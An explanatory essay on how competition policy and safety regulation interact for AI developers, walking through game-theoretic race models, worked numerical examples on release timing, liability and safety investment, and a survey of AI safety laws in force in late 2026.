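# Competition policy and safety regulation in AI: do they help or hinder each other?

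## The two policies and the argument that they conflict

Governments constrain the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) through competition policy, which keeps markets open to rivals, and safety regulation, which limits the harm that products may do. Most governments want both. Whether the two are compatible in AI is disputed, because competition may push developers to release systems before testing them properly. If so, a government that promotes competition before it has safety rules makes AI more dangerous.

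### What each policy does

Competition policy is the law and public action that keep markets contestable, meaning that a new or smaller company can still win customers from an established one. It bans collusion, such as price-fixing among rivals, and the abuse of a dominant position. It also covers merger control and duties to give rivals access to things they cannot do without. In the United States it is called antitrust law, and the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it at the federal level. The main enforcer in the European Union (EU) is the European Commission, and in the United Kingdom it is the Competition and Markets Authority. Competition policy addresses the market failure known as market power. A company with no serious rival can charge more and improve its product less because its customers have nowhere else to go.

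Very little competition law is written specifically for AI, so AI developers are mostly subject to the same rules as other companies. Giardini and Vaithyanathan (2025), in *Relevance of competition policy for AI innovation*, counted 978 competition measures and cases worldwide and found only 32 specific to AI. Most of the 32 were enforcement cases, including the European Commission's inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai and the British competition authority's inquiry into the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI.

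Safety regulation here means binding rules that require a developer to test, limit, report or withhold an AI system because of the harm it could do. Its enforcers are newer than those of competition policy. In the EU, the AI Office enforces these rules. It is part of the Commission, so the Commission polices both competition and AI safety. Enforcement in the US is more scattered. New York's law on advanced models, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, will require developers to report incidents to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and it lets the attorney general sue developers that break the rules.

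Safety regulation addresses two market failures. One is the externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the company that causes it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of Volkswagen recalling more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Courts can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes by holding it liable. If liability covered all of the harm, the company would have as much reason to prevent it as society has. Liability probably won't cover all the harm from AI. A diffuse harm, such as a loss of trust in online information, is hard to trace to a single developer. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer or insurer can pay, and people not yet born cannot sue.

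The other failure is hidden risk. Buyers who can see that a product is dangerous pay less for it or go elsewhere, which gives the seller a reason to fix it. But few buyers can judge the safety of a complex machine-learning model, and its developer may misjudge it too. Askell and colleagues point out that waiting to see which models fail is a poor plan for customers when a failure might be irreversible.

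Competition policy and safety regulation have different direct effects. Breaking up a monopoly does not make anyone pay for harm to bystanders, and a safety test does not lower prices. The two policies may conflict through side effects, because a change in the amount of competition may also change how much risk companies take.

### The argument in premises

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out an early version of the argument for AI at a time when hardly any AI-specific regulation existed. They drew on a formal model of an AI race that Armstrong and colleagues had published in 2016. Stripped down, the reasoning runs as follows:

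1. Making an AI model safer costs time and money.
2. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people other than its developer, and liability returns only part of that harm to the developer.
3. Rivalry raises the price of delay, because a company that releases late loses business to companies that released early.
4. So more rivalry lowers safety, unless a rule binds every rival.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three months of extra testing would prevent an expected $100 million in harm, of which the developer would have to pay $20 million. With no close rival, waiting costs the developer $10 million in postponed revenue, so it runs the tests. If a close rival raises that cost to $40 million, mostly by signing up customers in the meantime, a developer that looks only at profit skips them. The expected harm is the same in both cases, and the cost of waiting to society hardly changes,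 since the rival gains the business that the developer loses.

Two remedies would work in this example. Full liability would make the developer weigh $100 million in liability against a $40 million cost of delay, so it would test. A rule that made the rival wait as well would reduce the cost of delay to about $10 million, and then even the $20 million liability would be enough to make the developer test. A rule for only one of the two companies would make that company test, but its customers would go to the competitor, whose product is untested, so the argument concludes that the rule should cover every rival.

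The easiest premise to accept is that safety has a cost. Askell and colleagues mention data collection, testing, research into social effects, and the revenue a company gives up when it declines to build something lucrative, such as certain kinds of facial recognition. Safety spending matters to the argument because the same money and staff could have sped up the release. Some safety work also improves the product, and competition gives companies no reason to cut that work.

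The claim about who bears the harm is truer of some harms than others. A business that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model suffers directly when the model goes wrong, and it will pay for a better one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market like this, where the companies that use a model bear safety costs of their own. In its analysis, more competition among those companies generally leads to more investment in safety. The pessimistic argument fits best where the victims had no part in the sale, as in a cyberattack carried out with a model's help.

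The argument depends mostly on how much a company loses by delaying, and therefore on first-mover advantage, which is the extra market share or profit a company keeps because it released first. A first mover can lock in users who find it hard to switch, and it can get scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and face less uncertainty about regulation. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. They concede that AI may have no first-mover advantage, and describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. They also note that a leader far ahead of the next company has less reason to trade safety for speed. The number of companies is therefore only a rough guide to the pressure on them, since two closely matched developers may take more risks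 than six that are far apart.

If the premises hold, the result is a race to the bottom, in which rivals all take more risk than they would choose if they could decide together. One company cuts back on testing to get ahead, and the others do the same to keep up. Their relative positions end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but their products are riskier. In the worst case, Askell and colleagues write, the race continues until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner.

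One objection is that drug companies also gain from getting to market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of failures. These forces raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers accept. On this account, the argument counts against competition only when rules are weak, and competition may still do a lot of good once they are strong.

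### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two policies complements when strengthening one raises the benefit of the other. They call them substitutes when strengthening one lowers the benefit of the other, because it already does part of the same job. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Each figure is the net benefit of AI to society, counting lower prices, better products and harm from unsafe models.

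| | Less competition | More competition | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safety rules | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Strong safety rules | 11 | 18 | +7 |

Under weak rules, more competition lowers the benefit from 10 to 6. Under strong rules, it raises the benefit from 11 to 18. Strengthening the rules improves the effect of competition by 11 points, from −4 to +7, which makes the two policies complements. Reading down the columns, strong rules add 1 point where competition is limited and 12 points where it is fierce, again a difference of 11.

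The definition concerns only that difference, so two policies can be complements even if one of them, like competition here, isn't good on its own. Policies that are both good can also be substitutes. Suppose customers could see risk clearly and punished careless developers. More competition might then raise the benefit from 10 to 16 under weak rules and from 15 to 18 under strong ones. The gain is 6 points under weak rules but only 3 under strong ones, because strong rules already prevent some of the carelessness that customers would have punished.

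The distinction affects the order in which a government should act. In the table, a government that starts with weak rules and little competition can reach a benefit of 18 either way. If it strengthens the rules first, the benefit rises from 10 to 11 and then to 18. If it promotes competition first, the benefit falls to 6 and stays there until it strengthens the rules. On these numbers, a government that never expects to get strong rules should not promote competition, but on the second set of numbers it should do so straight away.

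### How many rivals, and what they may agree on

Competition policy involves at least two questions that people often confuse: how many rivals there should be, and whether those rivals may make agreements with one another. The table, however, treats competition as a single quantity.

Merger control, access duties and cases against dominant companies affect how many companies can compete, while the ban on collusion governs what companies may agree among themselves. Among the general competition measures that affect AI, Giardini and Vaithyanathan counted 85 on the conduct of single companies and 74 on mergers, but only 25 on agreements between companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses the two issues separately. It describes concentration in the supply of chips, where TSMC has a near monopoly on the most advanced semiconductors, and then the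 concern that fear of antitrust enforcement discourages frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, from working together on safety.

How many frontier developers a government wants is a separate question from what it lets them agree on. A government could want ten developers and still let them all agree on a minimum level of testing before release. It could also accept a market of two and forbid them from discussing release dates.

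Askell and colleagues compare a race to cut safety with a price war. In both, each company acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off. But customers gain from a price war, so competition law rightly stops companies from agreeing to end it. In a race to cut safety, the public loses along with the companies. They add that companies that agree on a level of safety can still compete in research. This is partly true, but an agreement to test for three months is also an agreement not to release for three months, and AI companies compete partly on speed. A pacing agreement, under which frontier developers would limit how fast they develop or release more capable models, restricts that competition openly.

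### Safety rules in force in December 2026

How worrying the argument is depends on how weak the rules are. The EU's are the most extensive. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, according to a summary of frontier AI laws by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. As the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and request a model's withdrawal, though it prefers to begin with technical talks. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.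 California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on the risks of each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users. Its AI safety framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to what a model can do, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Many other measures were voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a federal scheme of June 2026 for giving the government early access to models, testing agreements between five developers and a federal centre, and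 the safety commitments that leading companies signed in Seoul in 2024. AI executives also endorsed a White House accord in September 2026.

These rules fall well short of the argument's condition that a rule bind every rival. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of the company's safety framework, but the company writes that framework, and competitive pressure may already have lowered its standards. The Illinois audits will check whether a developer followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. Most duties in the American laws apply only above a size threshold, and *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The EU's rules are more demanding and also cover foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, but they don't bind a developer that stays out of the European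 market.

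## Economic models in which more rivals mean less safety

When no rule binds every rival, how careful a developer can be without falling behind depends partly on what the others do. Economists analyse such situations with game theory. They specify what each company would earn under every combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no company could earn more by changing only its own choice. Several models of this kind support the argument that rivalry makes AI less safe, but they also show how much the argument depends on the reward for being first.

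### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started the formal argument about AI with a model of a race between teams. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works without causing a disaster.

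Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions improves its chance of winning. It also makes a disaster more likely, but only if it wins, which happens one time in n with n equal teams. As more teams join, the gain from taking fewer precautions stays the same while the expected harm to the team shrinks, so every team becomes less careful. In equilibrium the level of safety is µ/(en), where µ measures how much skill matters to the result and e measures how much a team minds another team's success. If both are 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

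Even in this model, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows its own skill but not that of the others. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. With e at one half, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when skill matters little (µ = 1), but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when skill matters a lot (µ = 5).

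These teams have no customers, face no liability, and cannot delay a release to run more tests. Two economic models from 2026 are closer to an AI company's situation.

### When to release a system that may be unsafe

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask when a company will release its system. They begin with a single company and two periods. The system is unsafe with probability λ, and an unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period it is released. A safe system earns the company a profit of 1 in each period and gives consumers a benefit of C. A catastrophe costs society D, of which the company is liable for L. C, D and L are expressed as multiples of one period's profit.

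The company can release the system straight away. If the system proves unsafe, the company withdraws it, so the harm happens only once. Or it can spend the first period testing. The test never raises a false alarm, and it catches an unsafe system with probability β. The company gives second-period money a weight of δ, which is 1 if both periods count equally. Its expected profits are:

- release now: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL
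- test first: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

Subtracting the second from the first shows that releasing now is better when

(1 − λ) − λL + δλ(1 − β)L > 0.

The first two terms are the expected profit from selling an untested system for one period. The last term is the value of learning for certain, from the release, whether the system is safe. A test is less reliable because it can miss the danger. If the test catches fewer than half of unsafe systems and the periods count equally, testing is never worthwhile, and the company either releases the system at once or abandons it.

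To find the best choice for society, replace the profit of 1 with 1 + C, and L with D. Dividing everything by 1 + C then gives the company's own inequality again, except that D/(1 + C) stands where L was. So the company makes the same choice as society would if

L = D/(1 + C).

The right liability is less than the full harm, because a company that paid for all of the harm but collected only part of the benefit would hold back some systems that society would want. If consumers gain as much as the company does (C = 1) and a catastrophe costs 10, the right liability is 5.

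The model then adds a second company. If both are selling, they split the market equally, and each earns half the profit or pays half the liability. If only one released early and its system is safe, its first-mover advantage lets it keep a share k of the market, more than half, when the other arrives. The correlation ρ measures how far the two systems share risks. At ρ = 1, they are either both safe or both unsafe. Choi and colleagues expect correlation to be high in AI because developers build their systems in similar ways.

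In one example, a system is unsafe with probability 0.2, the liability is 5, the test is perfect (β = 1), correlation is perfect and the periods are weighted equally. Releasing early brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period (0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2), so a single company would test first and earn 0.8.

If two companies both release early, each bears half of the first-period loss and expects half of the second-period profit, so each earns −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. If both wait, each avoids the loss and earns 0.4. If only one releases early, it earns −0.2 + 0.8k and the other earns 0.8(1 − k). The table gives each company's expected profit for three values of k.

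| First mover's share (k) | Both release early | Both wait | Releases early alone | Waits while the other releases | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 | Both release early |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Both wait |

At k = 0.9, each company earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. If its rival waits, it earns 0.52 by releasing early and 0.40 by waiting. If its rival releases early, it earns 0.30 by doing the same and 0.08 by waiting. So both release early and earn 0.30 each, when they would have earned 0.40 each if both had waited.

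At k = 0.7, each company prefers to wait if its rival waits and to rush if its rival rushes, so both waiting and both rushing are equilibria. Choi and colleagues call the rushing equilibrium a race driven by "fear of missing out". It arises partly because a company that rushes alongside its rival bears only half of the first-period loss. At k = 0.6, the head start is worth too little to justify even half the loss, so both companies wait.

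When k is 0.9, a rule that makes both companies test before release raises each company's profit from 0.30 to 0.40. Both should welcome the rule, but an informal promise to wait would not hold, because either company could earn 0.52 by breaking it. When k is 0.7, a promise might be enough if each company believed the other. A rule for only one company would cut that company's profit to 0.08 and leave the probability of a catastrophe in the first period at 20%, because its rival would still release early.

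With C = 1 and D = 10, the expected benefit to society is 1.6 if everyone tests first and 1.2 if the companies race. A rule that requires testing therefore adds 0.4 when there are two companies and nothing when there is one, because a single company would test anyway. In this sense the rule and competition are complements, although competition does no good here even with the rule, because the main model leaves out price competition and a second company therefore does not lower prices. The model can show how rivalry affects the timing of releases, but not whether consumers are better off with one developer or two.

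Higher liability can also stop the race. At k = 0.9 the head start is worth 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.32 to a company, and the first-period loss from releasing early is 0.2L − 0.8. If L is below 5.6, the head start is worth more than the loss, and both companies rush. Between 5.6 and 7.2, it is worth more than half the loss but less than all of it, so the companies may both rush or both wait. Above 7.2, both companies wait.

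But 7.2 is well above 5, the right level of liability for a single company. At 7.2, a company without a rival would delay release to test any system with more than a 12% chance of being unsafe, although immediate release would be better for society up to 17%. The best level of liability therefore depends on how strong the rivalry is, and a court or legislature that ignored the market could easily set it too high or too low.

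### Too little early release

Competition can also make companies too slow to release. When the test is imperfect, both companies learn from a release, so each would prefer that the other go first. In the same example, if the test catches only 85% of unsafe systems and the first mover's share is reduced to 0.55, each company still earns 0.30 when both release early. If both wait, each earns about 0.26, because the test may miss a danger. If only one releases early, it earns 0.24 and the one that waits earns 0.36. Waiting is now better whatever the other company does, so both wait and earn less than they would if both had released early.

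Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. In a more general version, with liability equal to one period's profit, they find that companies may race at moderate risk and free-ride on each other's experiments at higher risk. At very high risk, nobody releases early, whether the companies compete or coordinate. Whether companies race or free-ride also depends on the first-mover advantage. When a system has a 60% chance of being unsafe, a race can arise if the first mover keeps more than 75% of the market, and free-riding can arise if it keeps less. Above about 73% risk, competition makes no difference. These systems are very dangerous by the standards of ordinary products, because liability is so low in this version that companies would readily release anything with less than a 50% chance of being unsafe.

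Greater correlation between the two systems' safety makes a race more likely. If the systems are similar and one is safe, the other is probably safe too. The first mover then expects a competitor in the second period, so it gains more from having locked in customers beforehand.

Too little entry would matter for products whose faults a company can discover and correct after release, but it is a weaker reason to hurry the release of systems that could cause a catastrophe. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither company releases early. The value of experimenting also depends on whether the company can withdraw the system. A company can shut down a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded.

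### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Choi and colleagues take the amount of safety work as given and leave investment in safety to future research. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, make that investment the main choice. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety work, which lowers the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

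An earlier version of *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), presented in April, explains what happens when more companies join the race. In the model, nobody knows when a company will finish, and the risk of catastrophe depends on how the winner divided its resources between speed and safety. A catastrophe hurts every company, but if there is none, the winner takes a prize. With more rivals, one company's extra speed has less effect on who wins, and each company has fewer resources, which weakens the incentive to race. On the other hand, a company's carelessness matters only if that company wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. This is the same dilution of responsibility as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

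The May paper concludes that splitting the industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 10, that a catastrophe means a loss of 20 for every company whoever causes it, and that the race has become so fast that a catastrophe is 40% likely when AGI arrives. Winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and losing is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8. Every company would be better off if nobody built AGI, because each would then get 0. But no company can stop the others from building it, so each still has a reason to try to win, since −2 is better than −8.

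Making a catastrophe more harmful would not change that preference, because the winner and the losers would suffer the same loss. It would give each company more reason to be careful, but no reason to let an equally careless rival win. This may explain why some executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where he is dean, that companies may also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

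The model has a critical market size, the number of companies below which each expects to gain from achieving AGI and above which each expects to lose. Giving every company more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic if the market is below the critical size, and more likely if it is above.

One explanation for the change is that companies differ in when they want AGI to arrive. A company that expects to gain from AGI hurries partly to collect the gain earlier. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, so the company can put a larger share of them into safety. A company that expects to lose would rather delay AGI, which gives it a reason to hold back. That reason weakens when resources are ample, because AGI is then close whatever the company does. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in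 an industry with few companies, even though it slowed the industry down.

### Mergers, promises and a public developer

If fewer developers would put more of their resources into safety, an authority that blocks a merger between two of them may increase the risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining ones so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. Competition authorities normally do close to the opposite. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. A government would have to weigh any gain in safety against higher prices and slower improvement.

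A promise by one company can help too, if its rivals believe it. In the invented example, suppose one company commits to enough safety work that its AGI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. For its rival, losing to that company is now worth −0.1 × 20 = −2, the same as winning recklessly. The rival no longer has a reason to accept a 40% risk in order to win, and may slow down as well.

By the same reasoning, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that puts safety first can reduce risk even though it adds a competitor. The project would need a real chance of finishing first, because companies gain nothing from the caution of a project they are sure to beat.

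Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about promises. In Gan's model, companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, during a period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three racing companies each spend 50%, get through this period in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If only one company slows to that rule's pace, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Gan also finds that rivals may respond to a small amount of restraint by speeding up, if the prize for winning is small compared with what each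 company would own anyway.

### The prize for being first

All of these results follow from assumptions that the modellers chose. A model can prove that a race would occur under those assumptions and show which quantities matter most, but it cannot show that OpenAI or Google is in such a race. Gan's percentages also rest on chosen assumptions, although they look like forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition for the prize so that three companies would choose to spend 50% on research. The model therefore cannot test whether that prize drives real companies.

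Such a model is more useful for seeing how the result changes with the inputs. If a head start counts half as much towards winning, the risk with three companies falls from 75% to 49%. If Gan instead assumes a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed, competition for the prize accounts for less than half of the extra risk from racing, on average. Most of the rest comes from each company ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. The prize for being first matters in either case, as it does in the worked example, where raising k from 0.6 to 0.9 made two cautious companies reckless.

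Choi and colleagues give several reasons to think that the first-mover advantage in AI is large. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. A developer with better AI can use it to write code and build the next model faster. Customers also find it harder to switch once an assistant has learned their habits. The cost of training the best models has grown so quickly that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers.

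The evidence for each of these reasons to expect a first-mover advantage is mixed. Choi and colleagues cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data gives less of an advantage when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops improving the model. Askell and colleagues pointed out that latecomers can also copy first movers. Choi and colleagues assume a value for k rather than estimating it. Their reasons make some first-mover advantage plausible, but a regulator can't use them to work out whether a company that releases a few months early will keep 60% of the market or 90%.

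Reducing the number of companies can weaken a race, but so can reducing the reward for being first, which competition policy can help to do. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, because they give customers an alternative to the leader's product. Requiring companies to let customers move their data and settings to another provider should have a similar effect. Such measures would make the market more competitive and, in this model, the race less likely.

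Gan considers the extreme case of this idea, in which every company publishes its discoveries about capabilities immediately. In Gan's model, no company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model ignores. Developers also cannot withdraw AI models that others have downloaded.

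### Whether safety costs speed, and who pays for harm

The models also assume that companies must give up speed or revenue to get safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, questions this for ordinary accidents, because preventing many of them also improves the product, so fierce competition should encourage it. Models in which safety improves the product can reach the opposite conclusion, that competition increases safety. The study also argues that companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading developers have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. The assumption therefore seems more reasonable for catastrophic risks than for everyday failures.

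The worked example shows that companies can race even when they face the right level of liability. A liability of 5 was exactly right for a single company, but two companies still rushed because each wanted to take customers from the other, and together they lost money by it. Correcting the externality would not remove this incentive to take customers. In the example, liability has to exceed seven times one period's profit to solve both problems, and it would not deter a company that could not pay that much.

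*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more optimistic about liability, although the companies in its model also race when they expect to lose money. It argues that well-designed liability would discourage unsafe releases even where the worst outcome is human extinction, because smaller disasters and extinction would stem from the same failure to control the system. A company that takes more care to avoid smaller disasters would therefore also reduce the chance of extinction.

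### From two rivals to many

The models agree more about the effect of going from one developer to two than about the effect of adding more. Choi and colleagues do not consider a third company. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) differs sharply in its conclusion from his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the earlier model, developers choose how few restrictions to place on their technology. Fewer restrictions make it more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A single developer is safest. When the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, two developers are the most dangerous number, and further rivals make all of them more careful.

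In Polborn's formula, developers gain less from loosening restrictions when they have more rivals, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to change the winner of a crowded contest. The benefit is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and the later paper on AGI, there is also an opposing effect. A company's carelessness does damage only if it wins, so a company with more rivals, being less likely to win, gives less weight to the danger. In Polborn's earlier model, a careless loser can also cause the catastrophe, so a developer cannot discount the danger by its chance of losing.

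Which version fits depends on the danger. If the danger is that the first AGI will escape human control, the winner's precautions matter most. If it is that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals or power grids, a careless release by any developer could be enough, and Polborn's version fits better. In that case, having more developers could still raise the total risk even if each became more careful, because more systems might fail. Gan finds this pattern in calculations for one to five companies when each adds its own danger. The step from one developer to two matters less to a competition authority than the later steps, because there are already several frontier developers and a typical merger would reduce their number by one.

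## Economic models in which competition improves safety or weak rules backfire

The racing models leave out the businesses that build products on a developer's AI model, such as a travel agency that runs a chatbot on it. If the chatbot misleads a customer about cancelling a booking, the agency loses the customer or pays a fine. The agency therefore has its own reason to want a safer model, and competition with other agencies can strengthen that reason.

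### Businesses that pay for a model's mistakes

Nikita Tsoy, of Sofia University, analyses this kind of market in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider sells access to a model to several competing businesses. The model lowers their production costs, but it also causes accidents, and the businesses bear the cost of those. More safety training makes accidents rarer. The companies move in this order:

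1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The businesses decide how much to sell.

The last step is Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which companies choose quantities and the price settles where customers buy everything on offer. With two businesses, the first sells

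q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

per consumer. Its profit per consumer is q₁², before it pays for its own safety training. The unit costs c₁ and c₂ include fees and accidents, and are fractions of the most that anyone would pay for the product. The substitutability γ is close to 0 for unrelated products and close to 1 for nearly identical ones.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and two travel agencies each have a unit cost of 0.4. Each sells 0.9/3.75 = 0.24 and earns 0.0576. One agency then makes its chatbot safer, which cuts its unit cost to 0.3. It now sells 1.1/3.75 = 0.293 and earns 0.0860, a gain of about 0.028. Its rival sells 0.227 and earns 0.0514, a loss of about 0.006. The industry gains only 0.022, because the first agency took some of its new business from the second.

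If the extra training costs 0.025 per consumer, which is more than the industry gains but less than the agency gains, the agency invests. The rival then does the same, since it would earn 0.053 by investing and 0.051 by doing nothing. This race raises safety but leaves each agency with 0.053, down from 0.058. The customers benefit because the price falls from 0.64 to 0.58, and their gain of 0.031 is nearly four times the agencies' combined loss.

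If the agencies could coordinate on safety, they would agree to provide less of it. The ban on collusion therefore protects safety in this market, but in a race to release first it may prevent an agreement to be careful.

Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. With enough rivals, they can also invest more than would be best for businesses and customers combined, although at a substitutability of 0.5 this requires at least eight businesses.

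However, adding a rival does not always make the product safer. With five agencies instead of two, an agency that makes the same improvement gains 0.021, while its four rivals together lose 0.010. The agency's gain is now almost twice the industry's net gain, so competition distorts its choice more. But its gain is smaller than it was with two agencies, because each agency sells less and so benefits less from a lower unit cost. If the training cost 0.025, none of the five would pay for it.

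The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer as companies collect more training data. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, releasing first brings no reward, and extra safety training never makes the product less useful. The competitors are the businesses that use the AI model. Tsoy suggests that adding more providers would lower their fees without changing anyone's investment in safety, so the result is little evidence about rivalry between frontier developers.

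### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider does not pay for accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model. It bargains over the fee after it has paid for the training, though, so the businesses keep part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a round of training costs 60 and saves each of ten businesses 10. The total saving is 100, but a provider that captures half of it in fees receives only 50, so it skips the training. Together the businesses would have paid the 60, but each bargains separately, and none will cover the cost for the other nine.

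This problem shrinks as the provider gains customers. With thirteen businesses, the provider would capture 65 and do the training. With enough businesses, it does so much that they stop adding safety training of their own, and each additional business then raises the total amount of training. The provider also invests more when it charges for subscriptions than when it charges per use, because a per-use fee raises the cost of each sale, so the businesses sell less and the provider gains less from a safer model.

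### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that requiring a minimum level of safety from the businesses that offer an AI product to the public can make the product less safe. In their analysis, a creator brings an AI model to some level of safety, and an adapter then improves it for a particular use. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

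In the main example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further step costs more than the last. If the creator and the adapter split the revenue equally and face no rule, each adds 0.25, the point at which the next step would cost more than the company's half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.5. If the creator did nothing, the adapter would still add only 0.25, so safety would drop to 0.25 and the creator's profit would fall from 0.1875 to 0.125.

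Now suppose a rule requires the adapter to reach a safety level of 0.49. If the creator does nothing, the adapter has to do all the safety work itself. It spends 0.240 to earn 0.245, so it makes a small profit and stays in the market. The creator collects the other 0.245 without spending anything. It therefore stops its safety work, and the final level of safety is 0.49 instead of 0.5.

| Rule | Creator adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
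|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach 0.5, adapter 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A lower floor has no effect. A floor slightly above 0.5 raises safety but leaves the adapter with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires for any revenue split in which both companies get a share. They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of the game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Floors backfired there too when they were just below the unregulated level of safety and applied mostly to the adapter.

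The last row of the table shows that floors for both companies help everyone. Safety doubles, and each company earns a third more. The rule has to bind both companies because a simple promise would fail. Once the creator had brought the model to 0.5, the adapter would do best to add only 0.25, which would give it a profit of 0.313 and leave the creator with 0.125. The creator would expect this and hold back.

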